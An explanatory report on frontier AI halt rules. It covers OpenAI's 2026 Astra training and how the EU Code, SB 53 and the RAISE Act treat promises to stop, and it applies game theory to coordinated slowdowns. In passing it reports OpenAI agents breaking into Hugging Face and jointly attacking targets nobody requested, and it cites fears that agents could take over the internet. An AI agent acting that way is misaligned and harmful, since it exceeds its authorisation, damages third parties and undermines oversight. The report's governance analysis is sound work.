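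On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, as in aviation and nuclear power. The requirement would apply whether or not a model had reached a threshold. It would reverse the order of events in August, when training could continue while OpenAI worked out how dangerous the model was.

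But OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, described its guidelines as a first attempt, and wrote that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". Another post on 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk*, covers how OpenAI contains models during research, how it tests and monitors models in internal use, and what protections it applies after release. The post appears to describe current practice rather than set out a new edition of the framework.

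OpenAI does not seem to have published the new edition by early December, more than three months after promising it. Astra has been above the Critical threshold and on sale since September. The next Critical model would still be governed by the same sentence that OpenAI read in August as permission to keep working.

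## Whether law turns these promises into duties

OpenAI was interpreting its own halt rule when it kept parts of Astra's training going in August 2026. Law could constrain developers more tightly, either by requiring a halt or by penalising companies that break their own promises. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does some of both for its signatories. California's SB 53 only holds companies to what they have published. New York's RAISE Act originally included a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, but the ban was removed before the act took effect.

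None of the three laws has an explicit exception for a reckless rival, but the two American laws let a company write one into its own framework.

### The European rule on proceeding

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that come with the most advanced abilities. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Providers can show compliance by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, but its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" that a company has met its legal obligations.

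The halt rule comes at the end of an assessment, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. A signatory first identifies the risks from its model, which must include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, then compares the result with criteria it has written itself. For those four risks, the criteria must include measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities. The signatory must also leave a safety margin in case its tests missed a capability or its safeguards fail.

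The company may then develop, sell or use the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or it can reasonably foresee that they soon will be, it must correct this before proceeding by adding safeguards and repeating the assessment. It must also withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary".

The Code's requirement is broader than most companies' own rules, since it covers training, internal use and release, and a forecast can trigger it. OpenAI's own halt rule arguably did not apply while the company was still unsure about Astra, whereas the Code required OpenAI to act as soon as it could foresee an unacceptable risk. But the Code applies to the risk that remains after safeguards, so OpenAI could have argued that its new security rules kept that risk acceptable throughout.

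The Code's main weakness is that each company defines "acceptable" risk for itself. Suppose two signatories have identical models and each estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe within a year. If one accepts any risk below 1 in 1,000 and the other accepts only risks below 1 in 100,000, the first may proceed and the second must stop. Each has to justify its criteria to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The office might question the first company's higher limit, but the Code does not settle which limit is right.

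A halt in training is also less certain than a halt in release. A company must complete the full assessment before it puts a model on the market, but during development it can rely on lighter tests at points it chooses, such as after a given amount of computing. Training continues if those tests miss a dangerous ability.

Signatories must also do what their own frameworks promise. At least once a year after a model goes on sale, they must review whether they have done so and record any failures. They can revise a framework, but they must explain the change and give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of approving it. A company that included a generous exception in its framework would still have to satisfy the Code's general rule.

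### Other companies' models in the European assessment

A signatory's evidence about risk may include market analyses of other models' capabilities. The Code's test is whether the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable. It neither endorses nor rules out the marginal-risk argument that OpenAI and Google DeepMind use in their frameworks. A rival's release would not change a tier defined only by capability, but companies may add "other suitable metrics" to their tiers.

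Under a second provision, if a company's model is no more capable or risky than a "safe reference model", the company can skip outside testing and need not publish a summary of its report on the model. The reference model must have passed the full assessment or have been on sale before the Code appeared. The company must also know the reference model in detail and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A model that a rival released recklessly therefore should not qualify, and a rival's closed model rarely could, because outsiders do not know enough about it. Even a model that matches a safe reference remains subject to the halt rule.

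The Code's only outright exemption based on other companies' models is from its security commitment. A signatory need not follow that commitment for a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. Suppose the best downloadable model scores 80 on an overall measure of ability. A company must protect a model that scores 82, but not one that scores 78. If a rival then publishes the weights of a model that scores 85, the company no longer has to protect the 82 model either.

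The exemption's reasoning is sound as long as the downloadable model is better at everything, because a thief would then gain nothing by stealing the weaker one. But a model that is weaker overall might still be better at designing pathogens, and the exemption does not specify whether to compare models overall or on each dangerous capability. The exemption is still narrower than Google DeepMind's rule, which can allow weaker security when a rival's model is poorly protected, even if nobody has published that model's weights.

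### What the drafts required

The Commission published drafts of the Code for general-purpose AI models on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. The first required companies to keep systemic risks below an "intolerable level", according to the law firm RPC's *EU publishes draft Code for general-purpose AI models*. In the second and third drafts, the rules on when companies could proceed made no exception for what rivals did, so there was none to remove from the final version.

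The drafters changed how a company would commit to stopping. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) required each signatory to write down the conditions under which it would not proceed and how it could resume afterwards. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also called for the steps a company would take to stop development, and for procedures to spot changes in risk that "warrant pausing development". It required at least one tier of unacceptable risk.

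The final text replaces these written conditions with the general rule against proceeding. This is better in one way, because the rule applies even to a company that never wrote a halt condition. But it gives outsiders less to check. A company's tiers now only have to include one that the model has not reached, even if the company would not stop there.

The second draft would also have put tiers on "a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" where possible. The drafters dropped this from the third draft because it conflicted with letting companies define tiers differently. With a common scale, the two companies in the example above could not have reached opposite decisions so easily.

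Deciding how to treat similar models was harder. The second draft encouraged companies to test less thoroughly if their model closely matched others. The third allowed this only for models derived directly from a safe one, and its drafters warned that a broad definition could open "a big loop-hole". The final version again lets a company use as a reference a model that its own was not built on, subject to the conditions for safe reference models.

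### Who signed

The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the halt rule. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). No Chinese company was among the first signatories, according to TechInformed.

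Signing matters most for companies whose own frameworks promise little. Amazon's halt rule covers only release, and Cohere's framework has no halt rule. Both companies have now agreed not to develop, sell or use a model with unacceptable systemic risk, though this affects Cohere only if it has a model advanced enough for the rules to apply.

Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice, so it has not accepted the Code's specific rule on when to stop. The AI Act still requires Meta to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may demonstrate compliance with the Act by means other than the Code.

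### California enforces what a company wrote

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. These developers must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, and reviews those thresholds and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally.

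The act does not set those thresholds or require a company to stop at any of them. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It requires companies to explain how they manage that risk.

If a company breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Companies also face penalties for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how well they follow their frameworks. A published promise to halt therefore becomes a legal duty, subject to any exceptions in the framework.

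Suppose three companies publish different rules for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. Company A promises not to release the model without a certain filter. Company B promises the same unless a rival has released a similar model without one. Company C promises that its leadership will consider the risks. A rival then releases a similar model without the filter, and all three companies do the same. Company A has broken its promise. Company B has not, because it used an exception it had published, and Company C has not as long as its leadership considered the risks.

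The companies have done the same thing, but only the one with the strictest promise can be fined for breaking it. This gives lawyers a reason to prefer B's wording or C's. A could also have changed its rule first, because the act allows 30 days after a material change to publish the new text and a justification. It could have dropped the promise on 1 April, released the model on 2 April and told the public at the end of the month.

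SB 53 can make a firm promise considerably firmer, if a company chooses to make one. If A's framework said that no change would take effect until six months after publication, dropping the filter overnight would itself breach the framework.

What rivals do has little effect on how the act defines risk. A company can disregard the danger from information that is already public in similar form, if it comes from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of general model that powers chatbots. The company can therefore disregard information found in a textbook, but not information available only from a rival's chatbot. This rule prevents a competitor's release from narrowing the legal definition of risk, but it does not stop a company from writing an exception for competitors' actions into its own framework.

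The maximum fine of $1 million is small for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, which takes in that much about every 26 minutes. If releasing a model a month early were worth $100 million, a single maximum fine would equal 1 per cent of that gain. An official finding that a company had broken its safety promise could cost it more in lost customers and staff than the fine would.

### The ban that New York gave up

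The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The ban applied no matter how weak the developer's own framework was. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

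The ban did not mention rivals, but the word "unreasonable" might have allowed a developer to argue that its release was reasonable because an equally dangerous model was already free to download. A court could have rejected that argument, whereas OpenAI decides for itself whether the exception in its own clause applies.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. The amended law follows California's approach and no longer contains the ban. Large developers must publish a framework and comply with it, and they face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. They must also disclose safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

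California's governor had already vetoed a similar ban in 2024. The bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

| Text | Does it require a halt? | Must a company keep its own halt promise? | Does it allow for rivals' conduct? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Yes, if a signatory finds the risk unacceptable | Yes | It lifts the security commitment for models weaker than a downloadable one | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
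| SB 53 | No | Yes | Only if the company's framework does | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Yes, before an unreasonably risky release | Yes | Not explicitly | $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE Act, as amended | No | Yes | Only if the company's framework does | $1 million, then $3 million |

### One document for the law and another for everything else

When a law enforces whatever a company publishes, the company's choice of document matters. OpenAI names its *Frontier Governance Framework*, not the better-known Preparedness Framework, as its framework under SB 53. The same document is the public summary of the framework that the European Code requires from OpenAI.

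Both documents bar release until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, but only the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model. The legal document describes its highest cyber tier in almost the same words as the Critical threshold, but does not require a halt at that tier. OpenAI writes only that a model "may be approved for continued development" if its remaining risk is acceptable, which implies but does not promise that development will stop if the risk is unacceptable.

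On a strict reading, OpenAI might have broken its halt rule over Astra without breaking the framework that California enforces. The attorney general could try to argue that the two documents should be read together, because OpenAI says they jointly describe its practices and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how it makes decisions. The ban on misleading statements could also apply if OpenAI had misdescribed what it was doing.

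The legal document is stricter in other ways. It covers disasters with more than 50 deaths, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands, and it omits the clause on rivals' releases. But it has little on manipulation, for which the Code requires measurable tiers. OpenAI calls its work on manipulation "exploratory" and sets out no tiers in the public version.

Anthropic similarly calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents, including the Frontier Compliance Framework it published in December 2025. Its conditional commitments to delay are in the voluntary policy, so California's penalty for breaking a framework applies to them only if the compliance framework adopts them.

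Anthropic's voluntary policy contrasts more sharply with the promise it made in Europe. Under the policy, Anthropic has no duty to delay a highly capable model if one close rival is careful and another is careless. As a signatory of the Code, it may proceed only if it finds the systemic risk acceptable, whatever its rivals do. It can satisfy both texts by finding the risk acceptable. In its voluntary Risk Reports, Anthropic assesses whether a model's benefits justify its risks, but the Code's rule on proceeding does not mention benefits. It is less clear how far that rule applies to a model Anthropic never sells in Europe.

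Companies have good reason to keep voluntary policies separate from the documents the law requires. They would make fewer ambitious statements if they could be fined for failing to honor each one, and a voluntary policy lets them experiment beyond what the law demands. But the split leaves OpenAI's plainest promise to stop training, and Anthropic's only explicit duties to delay, in the documents that regulators have the least power to enforce.

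### Enforcement by December 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

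At a briefing on 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a spokesman said the European Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German report on the briefing, calls a recall the strongest measure in the AI Act and notes that the Commission had not previously raised it publicly over specific incidents. A recall would take a model off the European market but would not stop a company in California from training the next one.

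The Commission also has to know when to act. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for a Chinese business news outlet, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the AI Act complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit. With so few people, the AI Office will depend heavily on what companies report about themselves.

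In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and calling for federal legislation to override them. The order cannot itself repeal a state law, and overriding one would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. Anthropic's current policy still treats SB 53 as binding. If Congress overrode the state laws without imposing a similar duty, American developers could again break their published frameworks without facing a state penalty specifically for doing so. The European rules would still apply to the models they sell in Europe.

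## Proposals to slow down together, and when a promise that depends on rivals holds

Between September and December 2026, the heads of the leading AI developers argued that the technology was advancing too fast and proposed ways to slow it down together. Nothing they signed or proposed obliges a company to halt. Anthropic voluntarily delayed one training run by at least six weeks. Most of the proposals, like Anthropic's 2026 policy, depend on rivals holding back too. A simple game-theory model shows when a company has reason to keep such a promise.

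### The statements of 12 September

Employees had raised the matter first, in July, when 1,386 people working at frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. It said that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow".

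On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive gave two reasons for slowing down (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had worked together against targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about such behaviour, but argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

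Amodei's plan has three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access whatever its rivals did. It did not promise to slow down alone, and Amodei specified that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

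Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk of xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the essay within nine hours. Hassabis added that the details needed working through. None of the endorsements Berkowitz quotes contains a limit, a date or a condition for stopping.

An agreement between competitors to hold back their products can breach antitrust rules, so Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination would need government support. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and said it need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their statements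 were a bid for regulations that would favour them, or an election stunt.

Amodei argued that democracies could slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if they slowed any more. A deal with China would remove that limit, but he expected only the narrowest version to be feasible soon, a ban on obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons. He expected an agreement to test models before release to be harder to reach, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself to be harder still.

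### The White House accord

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and after release. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it again. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

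None of the four layers requires a company to stop training or selling a model. If an auditor finds that a company's monitoring would miss a model breaking into other firms' systems, the board committee should make sure the company fixes the monitoring. In the meantime, the company may keep training and selling the model. The Seoul commitments of 2024 were stronger on this point because they included a promise to halt.

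Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that the White House announced no way to enforce it and describes it as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text leaves open that laws might follow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility".

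The outside audits could still make a joint slowdown easier, because a company that has promised to hold back only if its rivals are careful needs evidence that they are. But each company's auditors report to its own board, so the companies will learn little about one another unless they share the results.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, in his second essay on pacing. Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next model in November. It postponed this long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, until January because it had decided to require better alignment and better security for the weights than it then had. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident lay behind the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining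 to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety projects.

Anthropic's policy did not require any of this. It requires a delay only when rivals are behind or are all careful, and Amodei presented the decision as a higher standard the company had set itself. Anthropic also accepted a real disadvantage. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

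The delay is weaker as a precedent because Anthropic chose what triggered it, what standard to meet and when to restart. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026). Outsiders have no published test for judging whether January is too early. Anthropic also would not have broken its policy if it had begun training in November with the security it had then.

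The delay also does little to slow AI down. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group for which he wrote the piece, thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic postponed a training run but did not stop its research, so it can keep finding better methods and use them in January. On these figures, a six-week delay in training delays dangerous capabilities by 5 to 7 per cent of that time.

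That figure is disappointing if the aim is to give governments time to prepare, but less so for the aim Amodei stated. Six weeks of work might make the next model's weights much harder to steal, which would be worthwhile even if dangerous abilities arrived on almost the same day as they would have otherwise.

### A two-week wait and a proposed law

Anthropic made one promise on 30 November that will apply to more than one model. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment. He wants a law requiring every company to wait 60 to 90 days, to keep AI from building its own successors faster than people can follow.

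Lifland estimates larger effects for these waits than for the training delay. If companies observed the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

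Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, looked at a later milestone, superintelligence, and found that the short wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Their result does not independently confirm Lifland's, since both come from the AI Futures Project's model. The delays in both results are well short of the extra year or two that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk.

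In September, the mathematician Olle Häggström compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing to 50. In a scathing response to the second essay, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revised the 50 to 85. He thinks the car should stop. His comparison assumes that the edge is close and that nobody can see it, whereas Amodei believes that researchers can learn to see it by studying current models, if they have enough time.

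Amodei also proposed the only measure from that autumn that would create a true duty to halt. His outline for federal legislation would let the government, rather than the developer, decide to block the release of a frontier model, or its training and internal use, if the risk to the public were unacceptable. He wants states to be free to exceed the law's requirements, and he does not want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly supports both positions in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

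Lifland agrees that the government should have this power but expects the decisions to be contested because the science of risk assessment is immature. The AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power that companies devote to AI research. Unlike a rule based on thresholds, a cap would slow a company without anyone first having to prove its next model dangerous, but it would also slow companies whose models were safe.

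### OpenAI's proposed limits

On the same day, OpenAI proposed that developers agree to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, signed the proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards work before passing each one. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Altman and Brockman reason that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding.

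If developers adopted such limits, they would share a commitment to halt, and a company that reached a limit would have to stop until it had made its case. But OpenAI did not propose a first limit or commit to observing one before others agreed. Its strongest statement is that it would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control. OpenAI would decide for itself whether building a given model would surrender that control.

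A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as the common measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually come next, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). A model that gives each correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. Better models score lower, so under a limit, no company could go below a set perplexity without proven safeguards.

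Perplexity is attractive as a measure because an evaluator can calculate it in an afternoon, whereas companies can argue for months over whether a model gives "meaningful uplift". The measure would need a common text that no model had seen in training. Two models with the same perplexity could also differ greatly in how dangerous they are, because companies make models better at hacking or research by rewarding them for completing tasks, which need not improve their prediction of text at all.

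| Measure | What it holds back | Who must obey it in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Nothing directly | Anthropic, and OpenAI if it keeps Altman's promise |
| White House accord | Nothing | Six companies, with no penalty |
| Anthropic's training delay | One pretraining run, for at least six weeks | Nobody; Anthropic can end it |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Use of a new frontier model to improve later ones | Anthropic, as an experiment |
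| Amodei's proposed law | Training, internal use or release at unacceptable risk | Nobody until Congress acts |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Models past an agreed limit without proven safeguards | Nobody until developers agree |

### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies each have a dangerous model and must decide whether to halt. Each company's payoff covers everything it cares about, including profit and safety. If both halt, each gets 4, and if both continue, each gets 2. A company that halts while its rival continues gets 0. The result depends heavily on whether a company that continues while its rival halts gets 3 or 5.

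| | Rival halts | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Company halts** | 4 | 0 |
| **Company continues** | 3 or 5 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival halts. Halting is then worth 4*p* on average. If continuing alone is worth 3, continuing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) on average, or 2 + *p*. Halting is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or when *p* is at least two-thirds. At a 50 per cent chance, halting is worth 2 and continuing 2.5, so the company should continue. At 80 per cent, halting is worth 3.2 and continuing 2.8, so it should halt.

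If continuing alone is worth 5, the expected value of continuing is 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for every *p*. Even a company that is certain its rival will halt does better by continuing, because it gets 5 instead of 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had halted. The first version is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

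A promise to halt if rivals are careful works well in a stag hunt, because once the company has good evidence that its rival is being careful, keeping the promise is also in its interest. The promise is mostly useful for telling the rival this. In a prisoner's dilemma, the promise binds only when the rival is holding back, which is when the company could gain most by going on alone. The company then has a strong incentive to judge the evidence about its rival too weak to require a halt.

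The game the companies are in depends partly on how dangerous they think their models are. Suppose that continuing alone is worth 6 if all goes well and 0 if it ends in catastrophe. A company that thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in six values continuing alone at 5 and will never halt. A company that thinks the chance is one in two values continuing alone at 3 and will halt if it trusts its rival enough. Two honest companies could therefore respond to the same rival in opposite ways because they disagree about the risk.

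A law can also change the payoffs. If any company that continues faces a penalty of 2, continuing is worth at most 3 when the rival halts and 0 when the rival continues. Halting is then never the worse choice, even in the prisoner's dilemma. California's $1 million fine is far too small to have this effect, but the power to block a training run would be enough.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield name five things that make developers more likely to cooperate, each matching a number in the game: trust that others will cooperate (*p*), a large benefit if everyone does (the 4), a small loss from cooperating alone (the 0), a small gain from exploiting others (the 3 or 5), and a bad result if nobody cooperates (the 2). Most of the autumn's statements were attempts to raise trust. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust alone doesn't help,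 because the company would continue even if it trusted its rival completely.

Anthropic's delay does not fit either version of the game. The company held back without any assurance that its rivals would do the same, a choice that has a payoff of 0 in the game. The most likely explanation is that a short delay is a much smaller sacrifice than a halt and brings benefits of its own, such as better security and more influence with legislators. Companies in the game can only halt or continue, while real companies can hold back a little and see what others do.

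### Seeing a rival's choice in time

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, both companies can keep to a halt if each can see what the other does and respond. Suppose both have halted, and each will resume as soon as it finds that the other has. Neither can then expect to race alone for long, so the choice is between 4 for both if they stay halted and 2 for both if they race. Halting is better for each. The threat to resume is believable because a company whose rival has resumed does better by resuming too.

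Detection takes time, though, and the race may be over first. If the payoffs are monthly and a rival takes *k* months to notice cheating, a developer that cheats gains 1 a month for *k* months (5 instead of 4), then loses 2 a month (2 instead of 4). If δ is the chance that the race is still open a month later, cheating brings no net gain on average as long as δ^*k* is at least one-third.

If the race has a 10 per cent chance of ending each month, δ is 0.9 and a halt can hold if violations are detected within 10 months. If the chance is 30 per cent, they must be detected within 3 months. If it is 70 per cent, even one month is too long. The faster AI improves, the faster companies need to be able to check on each other, which is the best argument for placing evaluators inside them. Amodei calls placing evaluators there the key step for verifying any commitment to pace.

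Research on repeated games gives some grounds for optimism. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod describes two computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A simple program called Tit for Tat won both. It cooperated in the first round and then copied its opponent's previous move. But if two such programs are cooperating and one mistakes a single move for cheating, they start taking turns punishing each other. A developer that mistook a rival's safety research for a secret training run could end a halt in the same way.

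People who want to cooperate also tend to do slightly less than their share. In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001), Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr put students in groups of four and gave each 20 tokens to keep or put into a common fund that benefited the whole group. About half gave more when the others gave more, but most of them still gave a little less than the others' average. About a third gave nothing. If everyone gave 80 per cent of what the others gave in the previous round, contributions would fall from 20 tokens to 16, then to about 13, and to fewer than 7 after five rounds.

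Unlike students playing for small sums, companies have lawyers, investors and boards. But the same decline could happen among them if each company used its own judgment to match the others' safeguards and rated itself a little too generously. An outside evaluator who used one scale for every company could prevent this.

### Why knowing a rival's progress can make things worse

In the best-known model of an AI race, information can increase the danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus the team's safety level. The model also includes enmity, which is how much a team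 minds a rival winning safely compared with winning itself. Enmity is 0 if the team doesn't mind at all and 1 if it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

If everyone's capabilities are public, the leader chooses a level of safety equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If it took more care, the second team could overtake it by taking less. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, it chooses a level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent. Disaster is therefore most likely when the lead is small and the enmity is high.

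Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger tends to grow as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, and that adding teams can increase it, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. This is a problem for promises that depend on rivals, because a company has to find out how close its rivals are to know whether its promise applies, and it may then conclude that being careful would put it too far behind.

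However, the teams in this model choose once, at the same time, and cannot see or respond to one another's safety measures, so the model gives no reason to hide those measures. It suggests that evaluators should tell a company's rivals a good deal about its safeguards but less about how soon it will finish its next AI model. The model also assumes that there is a single winner and that every precaution costs speed. There might be more than one winner, and some precautions might help a company move faster by reducing the time it loses to security breaches and misbehaving agents. Nobody has fitted the model to real companies, so its percentages show whether risk rises or falls but are not forecasts.

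### Five rivals at once

Most frontier developers have more than one rival. If a developer promises to hold back only when all its rivals are careful, each additional rival makes the promise less likely to apply. With five rivals, each with an independent 0.8 chance of being careful, the promise applies only about 33 per cent of the time.

The result is just as discouraging in the stag hunt. If halting is worth 4 when every rival halts and 0 otherwise, a company should halt only when the chance that they all halt is at least two-thirds. One rival with an 80 per cent chance of halting meets this threshold, but two such rivals do not, because the chance that both halt is 64 per cent. With five rivals, each would need about a 92 per cent chance of halting.

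The result depends heavily on the assumption that developers act independently. They face the same laws, hire from the same pool of researchers and read about the same accidents, so they may well become careful or careless together. If one cause, such as a federal law, had an 80 per cent chance of making all five careful, they would all qualify 80 per cent of the time. A common rule can therefore make a conditional promise more likely to hold than five separate assurances of the same strength. The calculation is also too strict in requiring all five companies, since a halt by four would still reduce some risks.

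Conditional promises can also fail when every company means to keep them. If each will halt once the others have shown that they are careful, all of them could halt, but they could also all keep waiting for each other without breaking their word. To avoid this, one company has to halt first and risk the payoff of 0, or all of them have to halt together.

Treaties often solve this problem by taking effect only once enough parties have joined. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, came into force only after ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of those chemicals. Developers could likewise agree to a halt that takes effect once every company within six months of the frontier has signed the agreement and admitted evaluators. None of the proposals of autumn 2026 contains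 such a clause. The agreement would also have to cover China, whose best models, by Amodei's account, are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than that lead, so an agreement among American companies alone would not last until the work was done.
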